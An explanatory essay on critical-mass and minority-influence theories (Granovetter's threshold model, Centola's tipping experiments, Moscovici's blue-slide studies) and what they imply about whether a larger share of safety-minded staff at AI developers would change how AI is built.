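# Critical mass and minority influence in shaping technology development

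## What the question asks, and how the share of safety-minded people is counted

Critical mass and minority influence are two ideas from the social sciences about how a small group can change a larger one. They bear on the claim that people will make a technology more safely if more of them care about safety. This claim has supporters in artificial intelligence (AI). *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how their field might prevent a catastrophe. The experts spoke most about technical solutions, regulation, a basic science of AI and "spreading a safety mindset through AI research".

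The answer depends on what "care" and "more safely" mean. A safety-minded person is willing to give up some speed or profit to prevent serious harm from a technology. The direction of a technology is what its makers build, in what order, how fast and under which safeguards, not what they say about it. An engineer who thinks AI is dangerous but would not delay a product by a week is therefore not safety-minded, and a company that issues a new policy but carries on as before has not changed direction.

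### Three curves

The simple claim is that the change in direction, D, is proportional to the share of safety-minded people, s, so that D = k × s, where k is a constant. Raising the share from 5 to 10 per cent would then change the direction as much as raising it from 45 to 50, and each new safety-minded hire would have the same effect.

A critical-mass curve is flat at first, climbs steeply over a short range and then levels off. If the steep part were at, say, 25 per cent, a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would have almost no effect, while a rise from 24 to 26 per cent would produce most of the change. Such curves arise when people look at what others are doing before they act.

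The line may also stay flat however large the share of safety-minded people, because competition or the chief executive decides what the company does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the standard model of competition to the AI companies. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race. Racing wins the market if the rival slows down, and avoids losing it if the rival races. Each therefore races, although both would prefer that both slow down. A company whose safety-minded staff grew from a twentieth to a half would still face the same choice. Employees of frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day) described their employers' position in much this way in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the speed of automated AI research. Where the chief executive decides,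 the line is flat because everyone else can only offer an opinion.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that competition constrains the companies so much. He told Reuters that they exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination and that they could stop unilaterally, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Even if a larger share of safety-minded people made no difference at one company, it might make a difference across the industry. If safety-minded people ran all the competing firms, or wrote the rules for them, no firm would lose ground by slowing down. A larger share could also make things worse. McLean's interviewees counted their movement's support for the leading AI companies among its mistakes, and thought it had fed a race.

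The critical-mass curve and the flat line look the same at low shares. If 3 per cent of a workforce pushes for caution and nothing happens, 3 per cent may be too few, or no share may be enough. Only cases with larger shares, or experiments in which the researcher sets the share, can distinguish between the two explanations.

### Critical mass and its neighbours

In nuclear physics, a critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons. In a small lump, too many of them escape through the surface, but in a larger one, enough strike other atoms to keep the reaction going. The economist Thomas Schelling did much to bring the term into social science with *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), where he used it for activities that keep going once enough people take part and otherwise die out. An obvious weakness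 of the analogy is that people in a company, unlike uranium-235 atoms, differ in rank, skill and stubbornness.

Critical mass is the smallest group size at which a social change begins to sustain itself. A tipping point is the group size at which a small increase produces a large and lasting change in everyone's behaviour. For example, a company might have 100 engineers and an optional safety test that adds two weeks to every release. Each engineer has a threshold, the share of others who must run the test before he or she will run it too. The practice may fade if only ten engineers run the test, but may spread to the rest if thirty do. The first testers can come from a committed minority, people who keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. Both conventions and norms can spread this way. A convention is a behaviour people follow because others follow it, though another would serve as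 well, such as the layout of the test report. A norm is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, backed by approval and disapproval, such as the expectation that nobody ships an untested product.

The same company could adopt the test in other ways. Two of twelve reviewers might raise the same objection at every meeting until the other ten agree. This is minority influence, in which a smaller group changes a majority's judgements without the power to compel the change. Or the release manager might make the test a condition of shipping. She would be a critical actor, a person who brings about change through initiative or position, however few allies they have.

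Bargaining power is another form of influence. If the only six engineers who know how to run the training computers threatened to resign, management might give in without changing its mind about anything. The economist Albert Hirschman called the two options open to such people voice (objecting from within an organisation) and exit (leaving it). Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that disillusioned staff would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

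One can tell these mechanisms apart by imagining one change at a time. Doubling the number of ordinary testers would matter a great deal if the outcome depends on critical mass, but very little if the release manager decides. If management could easily replace the six engineers, they would lose their bargaining power, but their arguments would be just as good.

### Counting the safety-minded

Nobody can directly observe how much a person would give up for safety, so researchers and journalists instead count job titles, stated beliefs, signatures, or sacrifices people have made. These measures give very different results.

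One way to count safety-minded people is by job title. A widely repeated figure of 373 people in safety work at four frontier developers, or 3.4 per cent of staff, comes from the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The full column also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would not supply numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. Glass.ai found 373 among "more than 11,000" employees. Dividing 373 by 11,000 gives 3.4 per cent, which is if anything slightly high for that count because 11,000 is a minimum.

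The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people on temporary fellowships and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to find flaws), which inflates the count, but it could not find staff who leave no public trace. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low and again declined to give their own. Anthropic, with 119 of the 373, objected that it spreads safety work across its key teams. This objection has some force but is hard to check while the company keeps its figures private. A more basic problem with relying on titles is that a product engineer may be more willing than a member of a safety team to delay a launch for safety's sake.

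Surveys get closer to conviction. The largest regular one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisation collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023; about 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. How many of these researchers are safety-minded depends on which answer one takes as the sign of it:

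| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Substantial or extreme concern that AI will make false information easier to spread | 83% |
| AI safety research should have more or much more support | 72% |
| At least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power | 51% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about powerful AI with badly set goals | 46% |
| Most optimistic about the next five years if global development went slower than now | 34% |
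| At least a 25% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power | 26% |
| Most optimistic if it went much slower | 9% |

Respondents can support more research without giving anything up. The question about pace comes closest to the definition of safety-minded, because slower development is a sacrifice. On that question, 34 per cent chose slower development, 34 per cent chose faster and 29 per cent chose the current speed. But they were choosing a speed for the whole world, not for their own projects.

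The wording of the question also affects the answers. Fortune (2026) reports that in the 2022 round, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to extinction or something as bad, but 10 per cent when the question specified that humanity loses control of advanced AI. The second outcome is part of the first and cannot be more likely, so the gap must come from the phrasing or from who answered. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's peer-reviewed account of the 2023 round likewise found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they were asked. Researchers can also consider a risk serious without it being their main concern. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in an open question.

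The online publication Cybernews ran a newer, much smaller poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent of them wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. This may well be the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way even if Cybernews had drawn them at random.

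The surveys are weakest for the staff of frontier developers, the people who matter most to the question. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably under-represents them, because their companies publish less and less in the venues from which it took its addresses. The non-profit Palisade Research has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but it recruited them through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania reported, concedes that the group is unrepresentative and includes many safety-team members. The blogger thezvi claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the companies' culture discourages current employees from voicing concerns about safety. If so, public statements understate private concern by an unknown amount.

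Advisers and officials need to be counted separately. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a panel of 272 specialists who judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody takes further precautions. Such a panel resembles an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and advise governments. Because its members specialise in assessing AI risk, their alarm cannot be used to estimate the share of safety-minded people among builders or officials. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of a group closer to government, national security professionals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership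 in AI.

Signatures give a firmer count of safety-minded people, but the share depends heavily on which group they are divided by. In February 2026 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 160 signers at Google, roughly 0.1 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people employed by its parent Alphabet, and more than 40 at OpenAI, roughly 0.4 per cent of its workforce of fewer than 10,000. By the time Engadget reported on the letter, almost 400 people at Google had signed, or 0.2 per cent of Alphabet's employees. Most of Alphabet's employees do not build AI models, however, so the share among those who do was surely higher.

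*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures in one count from July 2026. That would be almost 11 per cent of the 11,000 employees in Olson's column, or about 0.6 per cent of Alphabet's workforce. Neither ratio is sound, because the signers came from nearly a dozen firms, as Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signers also differed in what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but who signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. It is also unclear how risky it was to sign. Chief scientists signed, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said, according to Axios, that his company had helped to shape the wording. Yet in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), taken from the letter's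 website on 28 July, 267 of 1,134 signers withheld their names, which suggests that nearly a quarter saw some risk in being known.

Giving up a job is better evidence of conviction, but much rarer. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February, for varying reasons. Even if all four had left over safety, they would be less than 0.1 per cent of those companies' staff. But resignations give only a lower bound on the number of safety-minded staff, because they exclude people who stay in order to reduce the risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, but told Palisade that he stays because he believes his work directly reduces that risk.

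The share of safety-minded people is about 3 per cent when counted by job title, 10 to 80 per cent by survey answer, and a small fraction of 1 per cent by public resignation. Anyone who claims that this share has reached or fallen short of a critical percentage needs to say which count they are using.

### Signs that direction has changed

The vertical axis needs as much care, because companies can easily change their language. Organisations are also prone to decoupling, where they adopt a policy on paper without changing what they do. Four kinds of event are harder to fake, and each counts for more if it lasts and competitors do not fill the gap.

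A delayed release counts when a developer has a model ready, or has announced a date, and holds the model back at some expense. According to Olson's column, former employees say they have rarely seen this happen over safety concerns. By September 2026, though, Fortune was reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to rising concern among researchers. A pause in training is a real change in what a company does, but its cause is harder to establish. The companies' own systems had been involved in serious security incidents shortly before, which might have forced a pause even if neither company had any safety-minded staff.

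Money and computing power are easier to track, provided one counts what a company spends and not what it promises. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to safety research. Within a year, Mint reports, the company had dissolved the team and both its leaders had left. Anyone who counted the pledge would have recorded a large shift towards safety.

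Abandoned projects are the hardest to see, since companies seldom advertise what they chose not to build. When an employee refuses to work on a project, the company may continue without them. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast (thezvi reprinted his statement). His resignation shows what he was willing to give up, but it changes the direction of the technology only if Google drops or delays the chips and no competitor builds them instead.

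Binding rules come last because they can constrain every competitor at once, which is what the prisoner's dilemma calls for. A company's own rule is not binding in this sense because the company can drop it. Google, for example, reversed its internal ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, as Axios noted. How much a law constrains developers depends on its terms. By Wiblin's account, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a dangerous model only by persuading a single court in Washington, and only for 45 days at a time, while the states would lose their power to require published safety plans. If that account is right, Congress could pass a bill on catastrophic AI risk and leave developers with fewer constraints than they have now.

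## How a committed minority can tip a group: models and experiments

If numbers alone can change a technology's direction, they most likely do so through tipping, in which a few people start doing something and others join because enough people already do it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the standard model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that people weigh the costs and benefits of joining, and that these depend on how many others have joined. The police are less likely to catch a rioter in a large crowd than in a small one, and a large strike is safer for each striker. A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, so it reflects circumstances as well as conviction. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. Similarly,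 an engineer on a temporary visa may want to see more colleagues object to a release than an equally worried engineer with a permanent contract.

### The crowd of 100

In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, those two bring in the third, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. The riot ends there, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

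Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that inferring what people want from what their group does is hazardous. Predicting what a group will do from what its members want is just as hazardous. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will go first. Its members are on average far more willing to act than the rioters, yet nothing happens. Surveys such as those of AI Impacts therefore cannot show how close AI researchers are to tipping, because they measure how worried people are, not what they would do if a fifth of their colleagues acted.

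The spread of thresholds can matter more than the average. Granovetter modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds were normally distributed around an average of 25, then increased the standard deviation while keeping the average fixed. The number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. A wider distribution includes more people with low thresholds, and a riot has to start with them.

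Whether a group tips also depends on who knows whom. Suppose a man will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 out of 100 people have done so. If he weighs everyone equally, he holds back. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, he perceives the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. Likewise, if a company's few safety-minded staff all work on one team, they could look like a majority to the people around them.

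In Granovetter's model, one missing person can stop a cascade because everyone always joins at exactly the moment their threshold is met. Macy and Evtushenko let people sometimes join a little early or late, with an average error of about 3 per cent. This removed most of the unpredictability, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Someone with a threshold of 2 will occasionally join a lone rioter, which allows the cascade to continue. One missing person is therefore unlikely to decide what happens in a company of thousands, though a shortage of people with low thresholds still could.

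### Adding people who act regardless

In Granovetter's model, r is the share of the group now acting, and F(r) is the fraction of people whose threshold is at most r. If 60 per cent are acting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will act in the next round, so the next share is F(60%). The process stops when F(r) = r.

A committed minority changes the equation slightly. If c is the committed share, then

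r = c + (1 − c)F(r).

Committed members always act, and the others act if their thresholds are met. *Tipping to Climate Action* (Wyse, Foxall and Tyson, 2025) uses an equation of this form to study when a minority can overturn a convention of inaction on climate change.

The company with 100 engineers and an optional safety test can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers. Let F(r) = 3r² − 2r³, which means that most of the uncommitted engineers have thresholds near the middle. About 3 per cent of them would run the test if a tenth of the company did, 16 per cent if a quarter did, and half if half did. Wyse and colleagues' model gives the same curve if each engineer remembers the last three colleagues she dealt with and does what at least two of them did.

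If ten engineers are committed to the test, they recruit two or three others in the first round, bringing the share who run it to 12.5 per cent. The share rises to 13.9 and then 14.7 per cent in the next two rounds and stops at 16.7 per cent, when the ten have recruited about seven colleagues. If twelve are committed, the share keeps rising until everyone runs the test. It rises slowly at first, to 26 per cent after ten rounds and just over a third after nineteen, and then reaches 98 per cent by the thirtieth. After five rounds, the share is 16 per cent in the first case and 22 per cent in the second, so an observer might well conclude that both campaigns had stalled.

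The tipping point lies between the two and can be worked out exactly. With this F, the equation factors into

(r − 1) × [2(1 − c)r² − (1 − c)r + c] = 0.

One solution is always r = 1, since everybody runs the test if everybody else does. The part in square brackets gives the resting points at which only some people run it, and these exist only while 1 − c is at least 8c. The tipping point is therefore c = 1/9, or 11.1 per cent. At exactly that share, a quarter of the company runs the test, and with any more committed engineers the whole company ends up running it. Because r = 1 is still a solution when c is zero, everybody keeps running the test even if the committed engineers later lose interest.

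These results depend on everyone being willing to join once enough others have. In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) object that this assumption tends to make the original model predict that either nobody acts or everybody does. They divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who may, and people who never will. If u is the share who never will, the equation becomes r = c + (1 − c − u)F(r).

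Suppose ten of the 100 engineers will never run the test, perhaps because their deadlines make it impossible. The tipping point rises from 11.1 to about 13.5 per cent, and passing it raises the share who run the test from 32 to 86 per cent. If twenty will never run it, adoption rises steeply but without a jump, from 29 to 50 per cent as the committed share goes from 16 to 20 per cent. Each additional advocate adds a limited number of converts, and there is no point of no return. With this curve, the jump disappears once more than a sixth of the company will never run the test, so a group may have no critical mass to reach.

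Wiedermann and colleagues found something similar when they simulated networks in which people respond to their own contacts. In one set of simulations, 56 per cent of the population was open to acting. A large cascade was possible when people needed about a fifth of their contacts to act first, but not when they needed half or four-fifths.

A cascade also requires that joining becomes more attractive as others join, which is not true of every shared effort. The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver made this distinction in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993). In some efforts, early contributions make later ones more worthwhile. If three engineers refuse to work on a project, management reassigns it, but each further refusal makes replacements harder to find, so the fortieth refusal has far more effect than the third. Such efforts are hard to start but tend to grow once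 they have begun. In other efforts, early contributions produce most of the benefit. The first few people to check a model for flaws will find the obvious ones, and the twentieth may find nothing new. These efforts start easily, but people then stop contributing because others seem to have done enough. Extra safety-minded staff can therefore set off a cascade in the first kind of effort, but in the second they may give their colleagues a reason to leave the work to them.

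### Where the figure of 10 per cent comes from

The often-repeated claim that 10 per cent of a population is enough to change the opinion of the rest comes from a computer model in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011). Each simulated person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of his opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both keep only that opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it to her own. Everyone starts with B except a committed minority, who hold only A and never change.

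Xie and colleagues derive a tipping point of about 9.8 per cent. B dies out above this point, but just below it, roughly 65 per cent of the population can go on holding only B for a very long time.

A committed minority eventually wins in any finite population, because a long enough run of chance encounters will convert everyone else. How long this takes depends on whether the minority is above the tipping point. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait, and a large group will in practice never tip. Above it, the time grows logarithmically, so doubling the population adds only a fixed amount, and even a large group tips soon.

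The low threshold depends on how easily these simulated people change their minds. Someone who holds B gives it up after hearing A twice with no B in between. Xie and colleagues say that their model suits cases where people lose little by switching, or where they switch without deliberating. In the model, everyone outside the committed minority can also be persuaded, and no rival group is equally committed to B. A frontier developer's decision about whether to delay a release meets none of these conditions, because delay is expensive, managers deliberate about it, and some people are as committed to speed as others are to caution.

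Other versions of the model give different thresholds. *The Emergence of Consensus*, a 2017 primer, reports thresholds of 10 to 40 per cent when the strength of commitment varies from person to person. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the more opinions there are among the uncommitted, the smaller the minority needed to win them over. This might favour a committed group on a question such as the pace of AI development, on which the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts disagreed, because a divided majority has no single convention to defend. But unlike the uncommitted people in the model, the researchers may be attached to their answers.

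### The experiment behind 25 per cent

For *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) built small artificial communities so that they could add committed people a few at a time while holding everything else constant, which nobody can do in a real organisation. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group had a picture of a face to name. In every round, members were paired with new partners at random, and both partners typed in a name at the same time. Each gained ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. The players saw only their own partners' choices and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name, although nobody had asked the players to find one for the whole group.

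At that point a committed minority started entering the same new name each time, and kept doing so until the game ended. Its members were confederates of the researchers, which *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes as computer bots. The ordinary players could not tell them from anyone else. The confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population in five groups, and 25 per cent or more in five others of matching size.

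The smaller minorities failed. Players sometimes tried the new name but went back to the old one, and by the last round only 6 per cent of the uncommitted players, on average, were using it. The larger minorities all won over most of their group. Where they made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the group adopted the new name by the end, and a minority of 31 per cent achieved complete agreement. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough for the minority to succeed.

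This is good evidence that tipping points exist among real people as well as in mathematical models. Since Centola and colleagues set the size of the minority themselves, and the confederates had no rank, money or inside knowledge, their numbers and persistence must have tipped the groups. The evidence for the precise figure is weaker. The largest minority that failed made up 21 per cent of its group and the smallest that succeeded made up 25 per cent, so the ten groups show only that the threshold in this game lies between the two. In a group of 20, one person is five percentage points, so the effect of the single confederate is less surprising than it sounds.

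Centola and colleagues fitted a model to the game. Its simulated players remember roughly the last twelve names they heard and enter the most common one. This rule correctly predicted 80 per cent of the real players' choices. For large populations, the model gives a more exact tipping point, a committed minority of 24.3 per cent.

This is much higher than Xie and colleagues' 10 per cent because people decide differently in the two models, which are otherwise the same, according to the supplement to Centola and colleagues' paper. Xie's speakers choose at random among the opinions they hold, so a few encounters can turn them. Centola's players want to match their next partner, so they keep using the old name as long as they have heard it more often than the new one. If players remember only the last four encounters, a minority needs a little over 10 per cent of the group to tip it; if they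 remember the last hundred, it needs about 40. People with long experience of the old way are therefore harder to tip, even if they have no attachment to it.

A committed minority also needs enough time. The trials lasted 45 rounds on average. In simulations of that length with 1,000 people, minorities of 25 to 30 per cent did not always bring everyone over, although nearly all of them did within 100 rounds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated committed people who moved around a network and met new neighbours. Even small minorities eventually won in most settings, but the time they took varied. Such delays matter for a fast-moving technology, because a testing practice that takes six years to spread through the industry may arrive several generations of models too late.

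Centola and colleagues warned that 25 per cent is not a universal value. They suggested that organisations might behave like the groups in their experiment, since organisations have clear boundaries and reward people for coordinating, and they noted that their result was close to the 30 per cent that Rosabeth Moss Kanter and others had proposed for women in companies. But the participants were choosing a name for a face. Anyone who applies the figure to safety staff at a frontier developer is assuming that the staff's choice resembles that one in every way that affects the threshold.

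### What moves the threshold

Later experiments changed the game to test what else could help or prevent tipping. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a new option to the established one. When two players chose differently, each lost the reward for matching and paid a penalty that was larger when fewer group members made the same choice, so early movers paid the most. A threshold model correctly predicted whether tipping would occur in 96 per cent of the groups.

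The groups often kept the old norm after it had stopped benefiting them. When the players could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, which made the norm harder to abandon. The people who moved first tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than the others. Andreoni and colleagues also report that the wish to avoid the costs of the transition often held back a beneficial change, and that a common understanding of the benefits helped.

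Most members of these groups already wanted to change but were waiting for one another, and there was no committed minority to win them over. If thezvi is right that employees of AI companies keep their worries about safety to themselves, their situation may be closer to this experiment than to Centola's. They would need a way to learn how many colleagues agree and to act together, which an open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier* can provide without changing anyone's mind.

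Group identity can block tipping. In *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, Ehret and colleagues (2022) ran a coordination game around the time of the 2020 elections in the United States. The players first settled on a norm, and the researchers then changed the incentives to favour another. In some groups the options had neutral labels, while in others they carried partisan political images that did not affect the payoffs. The groups with neutral labels moved quickly to the new norm, but those with partisan images kept disagreeing, which repeatedly cost their members money. If engineers came to associate caution about AI with a rival group, hiring more advocates of caution might have little effect on the others.

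Some choices also depend very little on what others do. *Integrating behavioural experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* describes a method for estimating each person's threshold from a series of choices in which participants see what percentage of their friends picked each option. Most people responded to their friends' choices in one setting, but most ignored them in another. Where people ignore each other's choices, a committed minority adds only its own members to the number who pick its option.

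The threshold also depends on which two conventions are competing. In simulated populations of AI language models, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a pair of conventions for which a committed 3 per cent of the population was enough to cause a switch in one direction, while the reverse switch took more than 63 per cent. Shymanski and colleagues caution that simulations with language models are still an unreliable guide to human societies, so we can infer little about a workforce from these figures. The asymmetry is plausible among people too, since one practice may be more appealing than another. Flint and colleagues list published estimates for human groups that range from 0.3 per cent, for certain linguistic, political and social changes, to 40 per cent, for women in leadership.

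### When the new practice costs more

The most important difference between these games and safety is that safety takes extra work. Centola's players could type a new name as easily as the old one and earned the same ten cents whichever name they agreed on, whereas an engineer who runs an extra safety test gives up two weeks.

Centola and colleagues explored unequal rewards in their simulations, though not with real players. Each simulated person multiplies the reward for matching on a name by the share of recent encounters in which he or she heard it, and picks the name with the higher result. A name that pays two and came up 40 per cent of the time therefore beats one that pays one and came up 60 per cent of the time. Putting this rule into Wyse and colleagues' equation, with a memory of twelve encounters, gives the following tipping points:

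| Reward for agreeing on each convention | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| The new one pays twice as much | just under 10% |
| Both pay the same | 24% |
| The old one pays twice as much | about 43% |
| The old one pays three times as much | about 53% |

The first two rows match the simulations by Centola and colleagues. They wrote that a bias towards the old convention would require only a marginally larger minority, which is true for a slight bias. But at a bias of two to one, the minority needed nearly doubles, and at three to one no minority is large enough. Making a safety practice less burdensome can therefore achieve as much as recruiting people who favour it. A committed 30 per cent would fail to spread the test if skipping it were twice as beneficial, but would succeed if someone automated enough of the test to make the two options equally attractive.

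Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that people benefit from matching their colleagues. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that in collective action problems, people who move early are often worse off for it, even when others share their reasons for a change. Some safety measures pose a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Axios described between AI companies, in which each person does better by not joining in, however many others do. Nobody then has a threshold below 100 per cent, so F(r) is zero and only the committed people act. Ninety-nine committed engineers would not bring in the hundredth unless they could penalise her for refusing, through disapproval or a rule.

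## How a consistent minority changes what others think

The hundredth engineer would also run the test if her colleagues convinced her that it prevented accidents. Someone who merely complies changes what she says or does to fit in with a group, and may go back to her old ways once the group stops watching. If she is persuaded, she keeps the new view when she is alone, and may accept hardship for it that she would not accept just to fit in. The players in Centola and colleagues' game only had to comply, since they didn't need to believe that the new name suited the face. In the tipping equation, persuasion raises c because it turns people who were waiting for others into people who act regardless of what others do.

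### The blue slides

Serge Moscovici, a Romanian-born social psychologist working in France, wanted to know how people with neither authority nor numbers persuade others. In 1969 he, Lage and Naffrechoux ran an experiment on this question, which Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016) describe in *Minority Influence*. Groups of six people, all with normal colour vision, named the colour of slides that were all blue and varied only in brightness. Two of the six were confederates of the researchers. In some groups, the confederates called every slide green. In others, they called two-thirds of the slides green (24 of 36, according to study notes from tutor2u) and the rest blue.

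When the confederates were consistent, the four real participants answered "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, or about three slides each on average. When the confederates wavered, the figure was 1.25 per cent, and in a control group without confederates it was 0.25 per cent. According to Macmillan's *Minority Influence*, only 32 per cent of those who faced the consistent pair said "green" at least once.

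The participants then worked alone on what they thought was an unrelated test, in which they named colours between blue and green. Those who had heard the consistent pair called some colours green that people usually see as closer to blue. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported in *Studies in Social Influence* that this shift was more common among participants who had never said "green" in the group than among those who had. This result interested Moscovici most because it suggested that a minority could change people's judgement without changing what they said in front of others.

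In 1976 Moscovici and Lage repeated the experiment and added groups in which the confederates outnumbered the real participants by four to two.

| Confederates in the group of six | "Green" answers, 1969 | "Green" answers, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two, inconsistent | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two, consistent | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four, inconsistent | – | 12.07% |
| Four, consistent | – | 40.16% |

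The consistent majority drew four times as many "green" answers as the consistent minority. But only people who had faced the consistent minority classified colours differently afterwards.

### From conflict to conversion

Moscovici called this private change conversion, and his explanation is known as conversion theory. The process begins with a conflict, when someone refuses to compromise and keeps giving an answer that everyone else finds absurd. The others look for an easy way to dismiss the answer, such as blaming it on bad eyesight or bad faith. Moscovici used two confederates because a group can dismiss one person as an eccentric.

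People respond differently to disagreement from a majority than to disagreement from a minority. According to Moscovici and Personnaz, people who face a majority wonder why they see things differently from everybody else, so they compare their answers with the group's and pay little attention to the slide. People who face a minority at first assume it is wrong. If the minority persists, they begin to suspect it may be partly right, and they look hard at the slide to check.

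This checking can change the majority's judgement, but its members avoid saying so because agreeing aloud would make them deviants too. The change therefore appears later and in private, most clearly after the minority has left. If the theory is right, two reviewers who raise the same objection at every meeting may lose every vote and still succeed, because their colleagues later look for the flaw themselves.

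Consistency matters most in this account, but a minority can vary its answers and still be consistent. In a 1974 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues, some confederates called every slide green, while others said "green" or "green-blue" depending on the slide's brightness. The second group drew more "green" answers from participants and seemed more confident, apparently because their answers followed a principle. By analogy, an engineer who opposes every release may persuade fewer colleagues than one who opposes only releases that skipped a particular test.

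The theory also requires the minority to look disinterested. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* lists objectivity, the appearance of being "unbiased rather than self-interested", alongside consistency, confidence and resistance to pressure. A safety researcher who argues for a larger safety budget is at a disadvantage because he would benefit from it. A visible sacrifice removes the suspicion of self-interest. Marková's *‘La dissidence d’un seul’* lists willingness to sacrifice oneself for the cause among the behaviours that Moscovici thought gave a minority its influence. One of his examples was Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who helped develop the Soviet hydrogen bomb, came to see the danger of the project, and lost his secret work and privileges when he became a dissident.

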